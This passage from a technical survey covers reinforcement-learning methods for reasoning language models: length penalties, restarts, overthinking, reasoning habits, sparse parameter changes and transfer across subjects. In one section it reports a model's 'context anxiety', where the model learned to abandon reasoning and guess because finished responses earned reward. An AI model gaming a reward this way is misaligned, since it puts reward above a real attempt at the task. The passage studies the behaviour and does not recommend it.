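To find out why, they had the models continue from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of wrong responses. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% was much less likely to succeed than starting over, and longer openings lowered the chance of success further. The models rarely recovered from an early mistake, however much they went on to write. So the length of a failed attempt is mostly a symptom of the mistake, and stopping it early would save tokens without correcting the answer.

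Wang and colleagues instead trained models to abandon a poor attempt and start again. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a decision to restart earns the estimated chance of success from scratch:

$$P_{\text{right}} \cdot \frac{1 - P_{\text{restart}}^{R}}{1 - P_{\text{restart}}}$$

The two probabilities come from attempts at the same problem with different openings, and $R$ is the number of restarts allowed. If those attempts are right 40% of the time and restart 30% of the time, and $R$ is 2, a restart has a reward of 0.52, so restarting is better only when the current attempt has less than a 52% chance of success. Training raised the share of restarts from 0.5% to over 30%, and the models scored higher than ones trained with DAPO using the same compute.

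He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 attempts per question from three Qwen3 models and compared the length of each attempt with the length of the correct attempts at the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest when an attempt was about as long as the average correct attempt, or slightly shorter, and fell as attempts got longer or shorter than that.

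Length made little difference on easier and harder questions, partly because accuracy had little room to vary. The smallest model, for example, solved 284 of its 396 easy MATH-500 questions in every attempt. A problem can also be so hard for a model that extra length doesn't help, so the results contradict a common assumption that harder problems should always get more tokens.

### Making a trained model write more

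*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three models distilled from R1 without training them further. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced it with the word "Wait". In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The same rise and fall appeared with all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Researchers call reasoning beyond the point where it helps "overthinking".

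Their explanation is that extra reasoning spreads out the model's answers. They picture the answers as a bell curve whose center is a distance $d$ from the right answer. If $s^2$ is the combined variance of this curve and a similar curve for the reward, the expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s^2}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

This is highest when $s^2 = d^2$. Up to that point, more spread puts more answers near the right one, but beyond it, too many land far away. As predicted, the model's answers became more varied as it wrote more. On this view, even the initial gain comes from wider guessing rather than better reasoning.

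The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The formula keeps the center fixed, so it rules out the possibility that reasoning could move the model towards the right answer. Nohara and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved the most common answer, though in models trained to different lengths. Repeatedly inserting "Wait" also puts a model in a situation it never encountered in training. The experiment gives good reason not to force a model to continue, but it is only weak evidence against training one to reason at length.

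Ghosal and colleagues found that splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by up to 22% over one extended attempt. This fits the finding that models rarely recover from a bad start, since a bad start in one attempt doesn't affect the others.

Some reasoning can still be far better than none. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) argues against longer reasoning on factual questions, but it reports large gains when models reason compared with when they don't. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1% to 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its hallucination rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%.

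### Penalties on length

The most direct way to control length in training is to give long right answers a smaller reward. One penalty that Nohara and colleagues tested, from Arora and Zanette (2025), gives a right answer of length $L$ the reward

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

and a wrong answer 0. The mean and standard deviation describe the right answers to the same problem, so hard problems that need long solutions don't lose out. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a right answer of average length earns 0.80, one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89.

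Another penalty, ALP, grows with the share of attempts that succeed, written $p$ here. In a group of $G$ rollouts, it subtracts

$$\beta\, L\, \max(p,\, 1/G)$$

With $\beta = 0.0001$, a 5,000-token response loses 0.45 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, but only 0.05 on one it solves 10% of the time.

Some rewards favor short right answers and long wrong ones, on the theory that a model that is failing should try harder. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* uses a cosine curve for this:

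$$R(L) = R_{\text{end}} + \frac{R_{\text{start}} - R_{\text{end}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1 as length approaches the limit, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response over the limit gets −10. Microsoft used the same kind of curve for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with a much smaller range of rewards.

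### How a penalty damages accuracy

A length penalty can make training discourage a right answer. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has six right answers of 2,000 tokens, one right answer of 6,000 tokens and one wrong answer. A right answer gets a reward of 1 minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, and a wrong answer gets 0. The short right answers get 0.8 each and the long one gets 0.4, so the group average is 0.65. Because the long right answer is below average, GRPO makes it less likely, as it does the wrong answer. If the long answer took an unusual but necessary approach, the model learns to avoid that approach.

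Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, prevent this by recalculating the size of the penalty for each group. They penalize only the tokens beyond a target length and set the penalty per token to

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of wrong answers}}{\text{largest excess} - \text{average excess}}$$

where the excess is the number of tokens over the target, counted as zero for wrong answers. In the example, with a target of 2,000 tokens, the largest excess is 4,000 and the average is 500. The penalty comes to 0.036 per 1,000 tokens, and the long right answer earns 0.857, exactly the new group average. Training then neither encourages nor discourages it.

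They estimate the target from the lengths in the group. If all the attempts have mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the right ones have $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$, the length most likely to be right is

$$\mu_2 - (\mu_1 - \mu_2)\,\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}$$

This assumes that lengths follow bell-shaped distributions and that correct attempts vary less in length than attempts overall. If all attempts average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the target is 4,200 tokens.

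The table compares several controls on the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The token counts are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

| Length control | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 24.2% | 9,980 |
| Cutting off reasoning at 4,000 tokens, with no training | 71.4% | 11.7% | 3,625 |
| Training with a 4,000-token limit (ThinkPrune) | 84.1% | 22.5% | 4,802 |
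| Tightening that limit to 3,000 and then 2,000 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 3,274 |
| Using the shortest right answer as the target (ShorterBetter) | 71.0% | 19.0% | 2,327 |
| SmartThinker with a fixed penalty | 80.3% | 21.7% | 3,644 |
| SmartThinker | 84.5% | 25.0% | 5,169 |

Cutting off a model that hasn't been trained to finish within a length limit does far more harm than training it to do so. Tightening the limit barely affected MATH-500 scores but lowered the AIME 2025 score by almost 6 points, so testing only on MATH-500, the easier test, would miss most of the damage. ShorterBetter's result suggests that the shortest correct answer is a poor target, and Hu and colleagues point out that this answer may be short only by chance.

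The AIME 2025 figures rest on only 120 attempts each, so SmartThinker's gain over the original model is one more correct answer. The losses on MATH-500 are much more reliable because they rest on 2,000 attempts. Average accuracy across the three tests was 60.7% for the original model, 57.5% with the fixed penalty, and 61.9% with the adjustable one.

### Rewards that can lengthen or shorten

Penalizing length on every problem can also backfire. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of $y - L/L_{\max}$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, responses first became shorter but later grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that the constant length penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Rewarding length instead made responses longer, but the later growth coincided with more repetition.

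Their own method, CARE, decides the direction separately for each problem. It sorts the rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half:

$$r = y + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $d$ is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. If 6 of the 8 shorter rollouts are right but only 3 of the 8 longer ones are, $d$ is −1, and the reward favors shorter rollouts on that problem until they are no longer more accurate.

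For Qwen3-4B, CARE raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut the average response from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. But plain GRPO, with no length term in the reward, reached 54.8% with 7,767 tokens, so most of the shortening came from ordinary training with a limit of 6,144 tokens. CARE's estimate of the direction is also noisy. When it used a random 8 of the 16 rollouts, it picked the same direction as with all 16 in only about 74% of the cases where the full group gave one.

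### Truncating or discarding long rollouts

Wu and colleagues leave the reward alone and cut off unusually long rollouts, but only when every rollout in the group is right. The cutoff is

$$T = \mu + 3\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths. With a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 300, it falls at 1,900. A truncated rollout usually loses its final answer, so the grader gives it 0. If this happens to one rollout in a group of 32, its advantage is −5.6, while each of the others gets +0.18. Such a strong push helps explain why truncating fewer than 0.5% of rollouts noticeably shortened responses.

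SmartThinker's formula sets the length penalty to zero when no answer is wrong, so problems that the model always solves have no direct effect on length. Wu and colleagues instead target those problems, where length is least likely to be useful.

The method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 52.2% and cut the average response from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Without truncation, the same recipe reached 51.5% with 6,879 tokens, so truncation shortened responses by about a quarter, but nearly all the accuracy gain came from the rest of the training. Applying truncation to every group, including those with wrong answers, lowered the score to 47.8%. A cutoff of one or two standard deviations made training collapse.

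The overall length limit matters too. With a limit of 8,000 tokens during training, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose slightly, from 72.4% to 73.2%. With a limit of 4,000, it fell to 65.3%.

Discarding long rollouts instead of penalizing them may not shorten responses. GFPO trains on only the shortest rollouts in each group, but when Nohara and colleagues kept the shortest 8 of 16, responses grew longer. They suspect that when long wrong answers are discarded, training can't make them less likely.

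### Retraining on short solutions

A developer can also let a model learn to reason at length and then shorten its reasoning afterwards. The Kimi Team (2025) at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this in *Kimi k1.5*. One method averages the weights of the long-reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly. According to a summary by the blogger morluto, the result keeps more of the long model's reasoning while coming closer to the short model's efficiency. Another method samples several solutions and fine-tunes on the shortest correct one. A third, direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer one answer over the other in each pair.

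Shortening the reasoning in *Kimi k1.5* lowered accuracy more on harder problems, as it did with ThinkPrune. The short version scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the long version, but on the harder AIME problems it scored 60.8%, compared with 77.5%.

Tang and colleagues likewise retrained Ring's base model on the shortest correct solutions, with repeated checks and circular arguments removed. This method can also select short answers that are correct by luck, but scores rose on all seven mathematics tests. Unlike ShorterBetter, Ring's training did not use the shortest solution as a target during reinforcement learning. Its next stage rewarded only correctness and format, so responses could grow again where length helped.

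The finished model's reasoning is short by current standards. On AIME problems that it and four other recent models all solved, it used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others.

### Setting the length in the prompt

The methods so far set a model's typical reasoning length during training. Others let the user choose the length in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 (2025), for example, trains a model to follow a token budget that the user specifies.

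Ring's last training stage gives users three settings instead of an exact token budget. Tang and colleagues set limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens for the three levels of difficulty. Rollouts that were unfinished at the limit received no accuracy reward, so the model learned to associate each level's instruction with its token limit. At test time, users select a setting through the instruction alone.

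| Setting | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

(HMMT is a university-run competition for high-school students, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers.)

Going from Low to Medium adds 22 points on AIME 2026 for about 5,700 more tokens, or 3.8 points per 1,000. Going from Medium to High adds only 0.6 points for another 12,700 tokens, or 0.05 points per 1,000, and a gain that small could be chance. On HMMT, High adds 4.3 points, so the extra tokens help more on harder problems. Low is enough for many easier problems, since 67.6% of those in the team's data needed no more than 4,000 tokens.

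Medium is therefore the sensible default, with High for problems where a few more points justify using more than twice as many tokens. A majority vote over three Medium attempts would use about 24,000 tokens, only slightly more than one High attempt. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that voting could be the better use of those tokens, although they tested much smaller models and compared voting with forced continuation.

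## What changes in scores, reasoning habits and the network

Reinforcement learning often raises test scores by a lot, but a higher score doesn't show what the model does differently. To find out, researchers have examined the model's written reasoning, its token probabilities and weights, and its results on subjects not covered in that training.

### Scores

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. With majority voting, the trained model scored 86.7%. Both of the trained model's scores are well above the average human contestant's.

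By mid-2026, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero had scored 92.5% on AIME 2026 after its second round of reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues list seven models that scored higher.

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 66.3 |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6 | 95.2 | 89.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.3 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
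| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.4 | 92.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.0 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 87.3 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 91.4 |

AIME no longer separates the leading models. The top seven are within 3.7 points, and one question is worth 3.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second on AIME but sixth on HMMT February 2026, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks seventh on AIME but third on HMMT. Scores on MATH-500 are also close to the maximum. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured 95.8% on it for openPangu-Embedded-7B-V1.1, a model with only 7 billion parameters. On HMMT and IMOAnswerBench, scores for the models in the table still span about 25 points.

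Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning is more informative than comparing these models with each other, because they also differ in size, pretraining and tokens per answer. But the measured gain depends heavily on how researchers test the base model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a MATH-500 score of 60.4% for Qwen3-14B-Base, while *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported 75.5%. Both teams then trained it with reinforcement learning on similar mathematics problems, and its score rose to 87.8% in the first study and 87.4% in the second, gains of 27 and 12 points.

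A base model can lose many points because the prompt doesn't suit it or its answers aren't in the expected form. In an extreme case, Open-Reasoner-Zero went from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500, and Kou and colleagues note that the prompt template lowered the first score. Some of the improvement in any zero RL run probably comes from learning how to present an answer.

### Defining and counting the habits

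Studies of reasoning habits look mainly for four kinds of behavior. The earlier competition problem, where $n = 12$ makes $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$ a whole number, can illustrate them:

- **Checking** means testing a result against a known condition, such as confirming that $12^4 + 289 = 145^2$.
- **Backtracking** means dropping an approach that has failed, such as giving up on testing values of $n$ one by one and factoring 289 instead.
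- **Setting a subgoal** means naming an intermediate target before working on it, such as first finding a formula for $S_n$.
- **Trying alternatives** means reaching the same result by another route, even though the first hasn't failed.

The first three definitions follow *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which assigns each step of the reasoning to one category. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) instead has a judge model count every instance in a response. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each habit at most once per response, even if the response checks its work five times. Totals tend to rise as responses get longer, even if the model checks no more often per thousand tokens.

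Judge models can even get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences written by OLMo-3, an openly documented model, before and after reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by one judge model's, because the judge labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second judge model's results were close to the experts'. Sixty sentences are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the disagreement is a good reason to distrust counts that no person has checked.

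### The "aha moment"

During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek noticed that the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In the example it published, an intermediate version was solving $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work without anyone teaching it to. The example is less impressive than that suggests, because the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did.

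Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base already wrote reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its responses with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking or reflection early in its run and a gradual rise later. It counted responses that contained any of several reflection patterns, so longer responses could account for some of the rise.

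*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for mid-response changes of approach. These were infrequent, and responses that contained them were generally less accurate, both early and late in training. Strict "aha" events, where the change also had to improve performance, were extremely rare. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing approach does harm, because the first approach may already have been failing.

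Kou and colleagues used 120 model checkpoints and released models to trace where the word "wait" comes from. In 18 zero-RL runs, the base models almost never used the word before training. The median run gained 42.9 points on MATH-500, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18. Open-Reasoner-Zero used it 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hmm" and "let me check" didn't take its place.

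Training data was a much more common source. Fourteen models started without the word and then learned from reasoning examples, and 13 of them picked it up. OLMo-3's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, on data that included reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 in the finished base model to 12.4. R1-Zero's "aha moment" looks like the same kind of amplification, since its base model, V3-Base, already used the word.

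The one exception among the 18 runs began with Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, whose pretraining may have included reasoning examples. Their evidence covers models of up to 32 billion parameters and concerns only the word "wait", so it can miss cases where a model checks its work without writing that word.

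To test whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to errors, they also gave the model partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error, and recorded how often the word appeared within the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 checkpoint | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The trained model interrupted itself more often in both cases, but the increase was much larger after real errors. So reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at reacting to mistakes, at least to arithmetic slips of this kind, although it didn't introduce the word.

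Cheng and colleagues compared whole solution strategies rather than phrases. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base, both before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and had a language model group the solutions by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. A model's separate responses can therefore become more alike even as it reconsiders more within each one.

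### Adding and removing habits before training

Differences in base models' habits may explain why some improve more than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested this idea on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of habits such as checking and backtracking, even models that had lacked those habits made large gains in reinforcement learning. Because the researchers added the habits deliberately, this is evidence that the habits cause the improvement. Checking and backtracking mattered most, which makes sense for a puzzle that people solve mainly by trying combinations and rejecting them. The results may not carry over to programming or writing.

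Kou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with only the word "Wait". They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 updates of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in 3.1 million tokens. Over the same updates, its MATH-500 score rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

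Training also removed the word "Wait" when the response limit was raised from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. This suggests that the word didn't disappear just because training shortened responses to fit the lower limit, which nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached. The Countdown and MATH results are compatible if reinforcement learning keeps a habit only when it helps to earn rewards. Countdown is hard to solve without backtracking, whereas Qwen2.5-Math could evidently solve many more MATH problems without writing "Wait".

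### What Ring does at a trillion parameters

Tang and colleagues describe five behaviors in Ring-2.5-1T-Zero that they did not reward directly:

| Behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Human-sounding remarks | The model refers to a "brain fart" or decides to "wing it" |
| Structured format | It divides a solution into numbered steps with headings |
| Checking | It works out the volume of liquid in a tank, then confirms it with a known formula |
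| Trying alternatives | It solves a probability problem in more than one way before answering |
| "Context anxiety" | It stops reasoning and guesses as it nears what it takes to be its token limit |

The last behavior follows from the reward. A finished response in the right format earns a point even if the answer is wrong, and a guess might earn the accuracy point too. In the published example, the task is to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. The model gives up and guesses 20, which is the number of smallest triangles. The full count is 110. Each triangle is bounded by the diagonal, one of the 11 horizontal lines, and one of the 10 vertical lines that don't meet that horizontal line on the diagonal, which gives 11 × 10 triangles.

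Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to develop structured formatting and checking, while their larger model did not. They take this as evidence that scale makes such designs unnecessary. That may be true for this model family, but they document the five behaviors with selected examples rather than counts. They suggest that the informal remarks come from internet forums in the pretraining data, and some of the other behaviors could have the same origin.

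### A small share of tokens decides the outcome

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much reinforcement learning changes each token choice. The researchers took responses from trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and, at every position, compared the trained model's probabilities with the base model's. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m$:

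$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, m)$$

The divergence between the models is zero when they agree completely and at most 0.69. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. On average, the divergence was largest at the start of a response, which sets the approach, with a smaller rise near the end.

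They then swapped tokens between the models to test whether the few large changes matter. One model generated the response, and the other supplied the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly, up to a set number of times.

| Swap on AIME 2024 | Tokens changed per response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens in base model's responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| Base tokens in SimpleRL model's responses | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
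| DAPO tokens in base model's responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| Base tokens in DAPO model's responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

A few dozen tokens were enough to give the base model SimpleRL's full gain, and a similar number erased it. The base model can evidently carry out most of a solution once something steers it the right way. But the trained model had to choose the tokens and identify where they belonged, so this doesn't mean the base model could have found the way by itself.

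At positions where training greatly changed the model's predictions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

The team found the same sparsity in other Qwen models and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and on science questions as well as mathematics. The sparsity may be weaker in much longer runs, since DAPO, which improved the model more, also changed more tokens.

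### How many weights move

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. This does not follow from the small number of changed tokens, because every weight can affect every token. Nearly every weight matrix had a similarly small share of changes, so the changes were not confined to a few layers. When the researchers trained only the weights that had changed, the model reached the same test accuracy and ended up nearly identical to the fully trained one.

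The weight changes were sparse, but in almost every matrix they were nearly full-rank, so a few basic patterns could not reproduce them. Rounding may explain part of the sparsity. In BF16, a weight near 0.01 has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that could take around 30 updates in the same direction, and smaller movements would look like no change. The sparsity percentages may therefore depend on the number format and learning rate as well as on reinforcement learning.

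### Changed answers, unchanged error signals

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) asked whether a model improves because it forms a clearer internal signal of its own mistakes. They examined the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading text, at 13 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B. During that training, the model's first-attempt score on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

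They inserted errors into correct solutions by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operation or rescaling a result. For each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden states to predict whether the solution contains an error. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random faulty example above a random correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

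For the added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range within the margin of error. It was just as flat for the other two error types. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, confirmed that the method could detect a change. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps. In this model, training changed how the network represents its answer but not the signal for arithmetic errors.

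The title goes further than the evidence supports. The experiment covers one small model on grade-school arithmetic, with a gain of only 3.3 points. The first checkpoint comes after 200 updates, so the study would miss anything that changed before then. Also, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

OLMo-3's improved reaction to errors could be consistent with this result, because a model could have the same internal signal before and after training but learn to act on it more often. However, no one has shown this in a single model, and OLMo-3 is larger and gained far more from training.

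### Transfer to other subjects

A fair way to test transfer is to train copies of one model on the same subject by different methods. Huan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised training on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with problems from the same collection and added Google's Gemma 3 12B, which was already instruction-tuned. Each cell gives the scores of the starting model, the supervised copy and the reinforcement learning copy, in that order.

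| Test | Qwen3, 2025 study | Qwen3, 2026 study | Gemma 3, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 / 52.0 / 55.7 | 14.3 / 63.0 / 33.1 | 25.9 / 31.4 / 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 / 21.9 / 40.6 | 29.4 / 18.8 / 35.3 | 30.5 / 8.9 / 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 / 55.9 / 57.7 | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 32.8 / 35.9 |
| IF-Eval | 69.2 / 42.3 / 70.0 | 66.2 / 22.0 / 59.6 | 69.3 / 23.9 / 68.1 |
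| HaluEval | 35.7 / 2.3 / 40.7 | 35.8 / 0.0 / 29.1 | 61.2 / 0.0 / 60.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 / 38.2 / 74.0 | 50.0 / 66.7 / 63.5 | 76.5 / 67.4 / 68.1 |

(HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize made-up information, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved Qwen3's programming and science scores in both studies, but it did little for Gemma's programming and slightly lowered its science score. Starting from the same base model, Huan and colleagues found small gains in instruction following and in recognizing made-up information, while Cheng and colleagues found losses of about 7 points in each. Supervised training usually did much more damage than reinforcement learning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a better balance of skills than supervised training, but produced limited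 gains outside mathematics.

The 2025 comparison is fairer in one respect, because its two copies of Qwen3 improved by similar amounts on AIME. In the 2026 study, the supervised copy gained 49 points and the other gained 19. The supervised copy may therefore have lost more elsewhere partly because it had changed more.

The answer format also distorts the results. A model that guessed would get about half of HaluEval's yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the model failed to answer in the expected form. The supervised Qwen3 gained almost 17 points on MC-TACO, where Cheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading generated text. Some of what looks like forgotten knowledge is therefore probably a formatting failure, though this is still a problem for users.

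Gains can be misleading because the base model's measured score can differ between studies. On ACPBench, a planning test, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7% in the 2025 study and 54.3% in the 2026 one. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 65.4% and 66.1%. The apparent transfer from mathematics to planning was therefore about 55 points in the 2025 study and 12 points in the 2026 one.

Huan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to smaller changes inside the network. They measured how far training shifted the hidden states, and on mathematics the average shift was 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with supervised training. On tests that need little reasoning, however, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. The supervised copy still did far worse on those tests, so the average shift is a poor guide to what a model loses.

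Adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics training raised Qwen3's score on CodeContests from 23.6% to 30.2% and on AIME 2024 from 33.1% to 46.2%, but lowered instruction following by another 3 points. Mathematics training also lowered Qwen3's tool-use score from 30.9% to 22.7% and its score on WildGuardTest, which tests refusal of harmful requests, from 74.0% to 66.3%. Gemma's tool use improved by 9 points and its refusals barely changed, so these declines don't occur in every model.

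Neither study measured calibration, which a KL penalty helped to preserve in the *CARE-RFT* experiments.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their simplified model, a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favors the set of strategies, $S$, with the most support from related practice problems, and keeps the base model's relative preferences within that set. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, the chance of picking a working one becomes

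$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability of picking a strategy from the set. Suppose the base model picks algebra 40% of the time, geometry 40% and exhaustive search 20%, and practice favors algebra and search. On a new problem that only algebra can solve, the chance of picking a working strategy rises from 40% to 67%. On one that only geometry can solve, it falls from 40% to zero.

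Supervised training favors only the strategies its examples use, so it can rule out more of the ones a new subject needs. This would explain why the same mathematics problems help with one subject and hurt another, and why two base models respond differently. But the formula describes an idealized limit in which practice problems don't affect one another and the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. It matches the direction of the results better than their size.

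## New abilities or better use of old ones

In Cheng and colleagues' simplified model, training only shifts probability among strategies the base model already has. Researchers disagree about whether real training ever does more. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "new ability", which can mean several things:

- Reliability: the model solves in one attempt what used to take it many.
- Reach: the model solves a problem within, say, 256 attempts that the base model failed 256 times.
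- Composition: the model combines steps it already knew into longer solutions than any in its pretraining data.
- Knowledge: the model uses a fact or technique that its pretraining never supplied.

Nobody disputes that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1, which is by definition a gain in reliability. The disagreement is about its effects on reach, composition and knowledge.

### Counting what a model can reach

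If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $N$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 256 responses are correct. For $k = 128$, this estimate is 75%, while substituting 2/256 for $p$ in the first formula gives only 63%. Unlike the estimate based on selections, this substitution gives results that are too low on average. When $k$ equals $N$, though, the estimate for a single problem is 100% if any response is correct and 0 otherwise, so it can depend on one lucky response.

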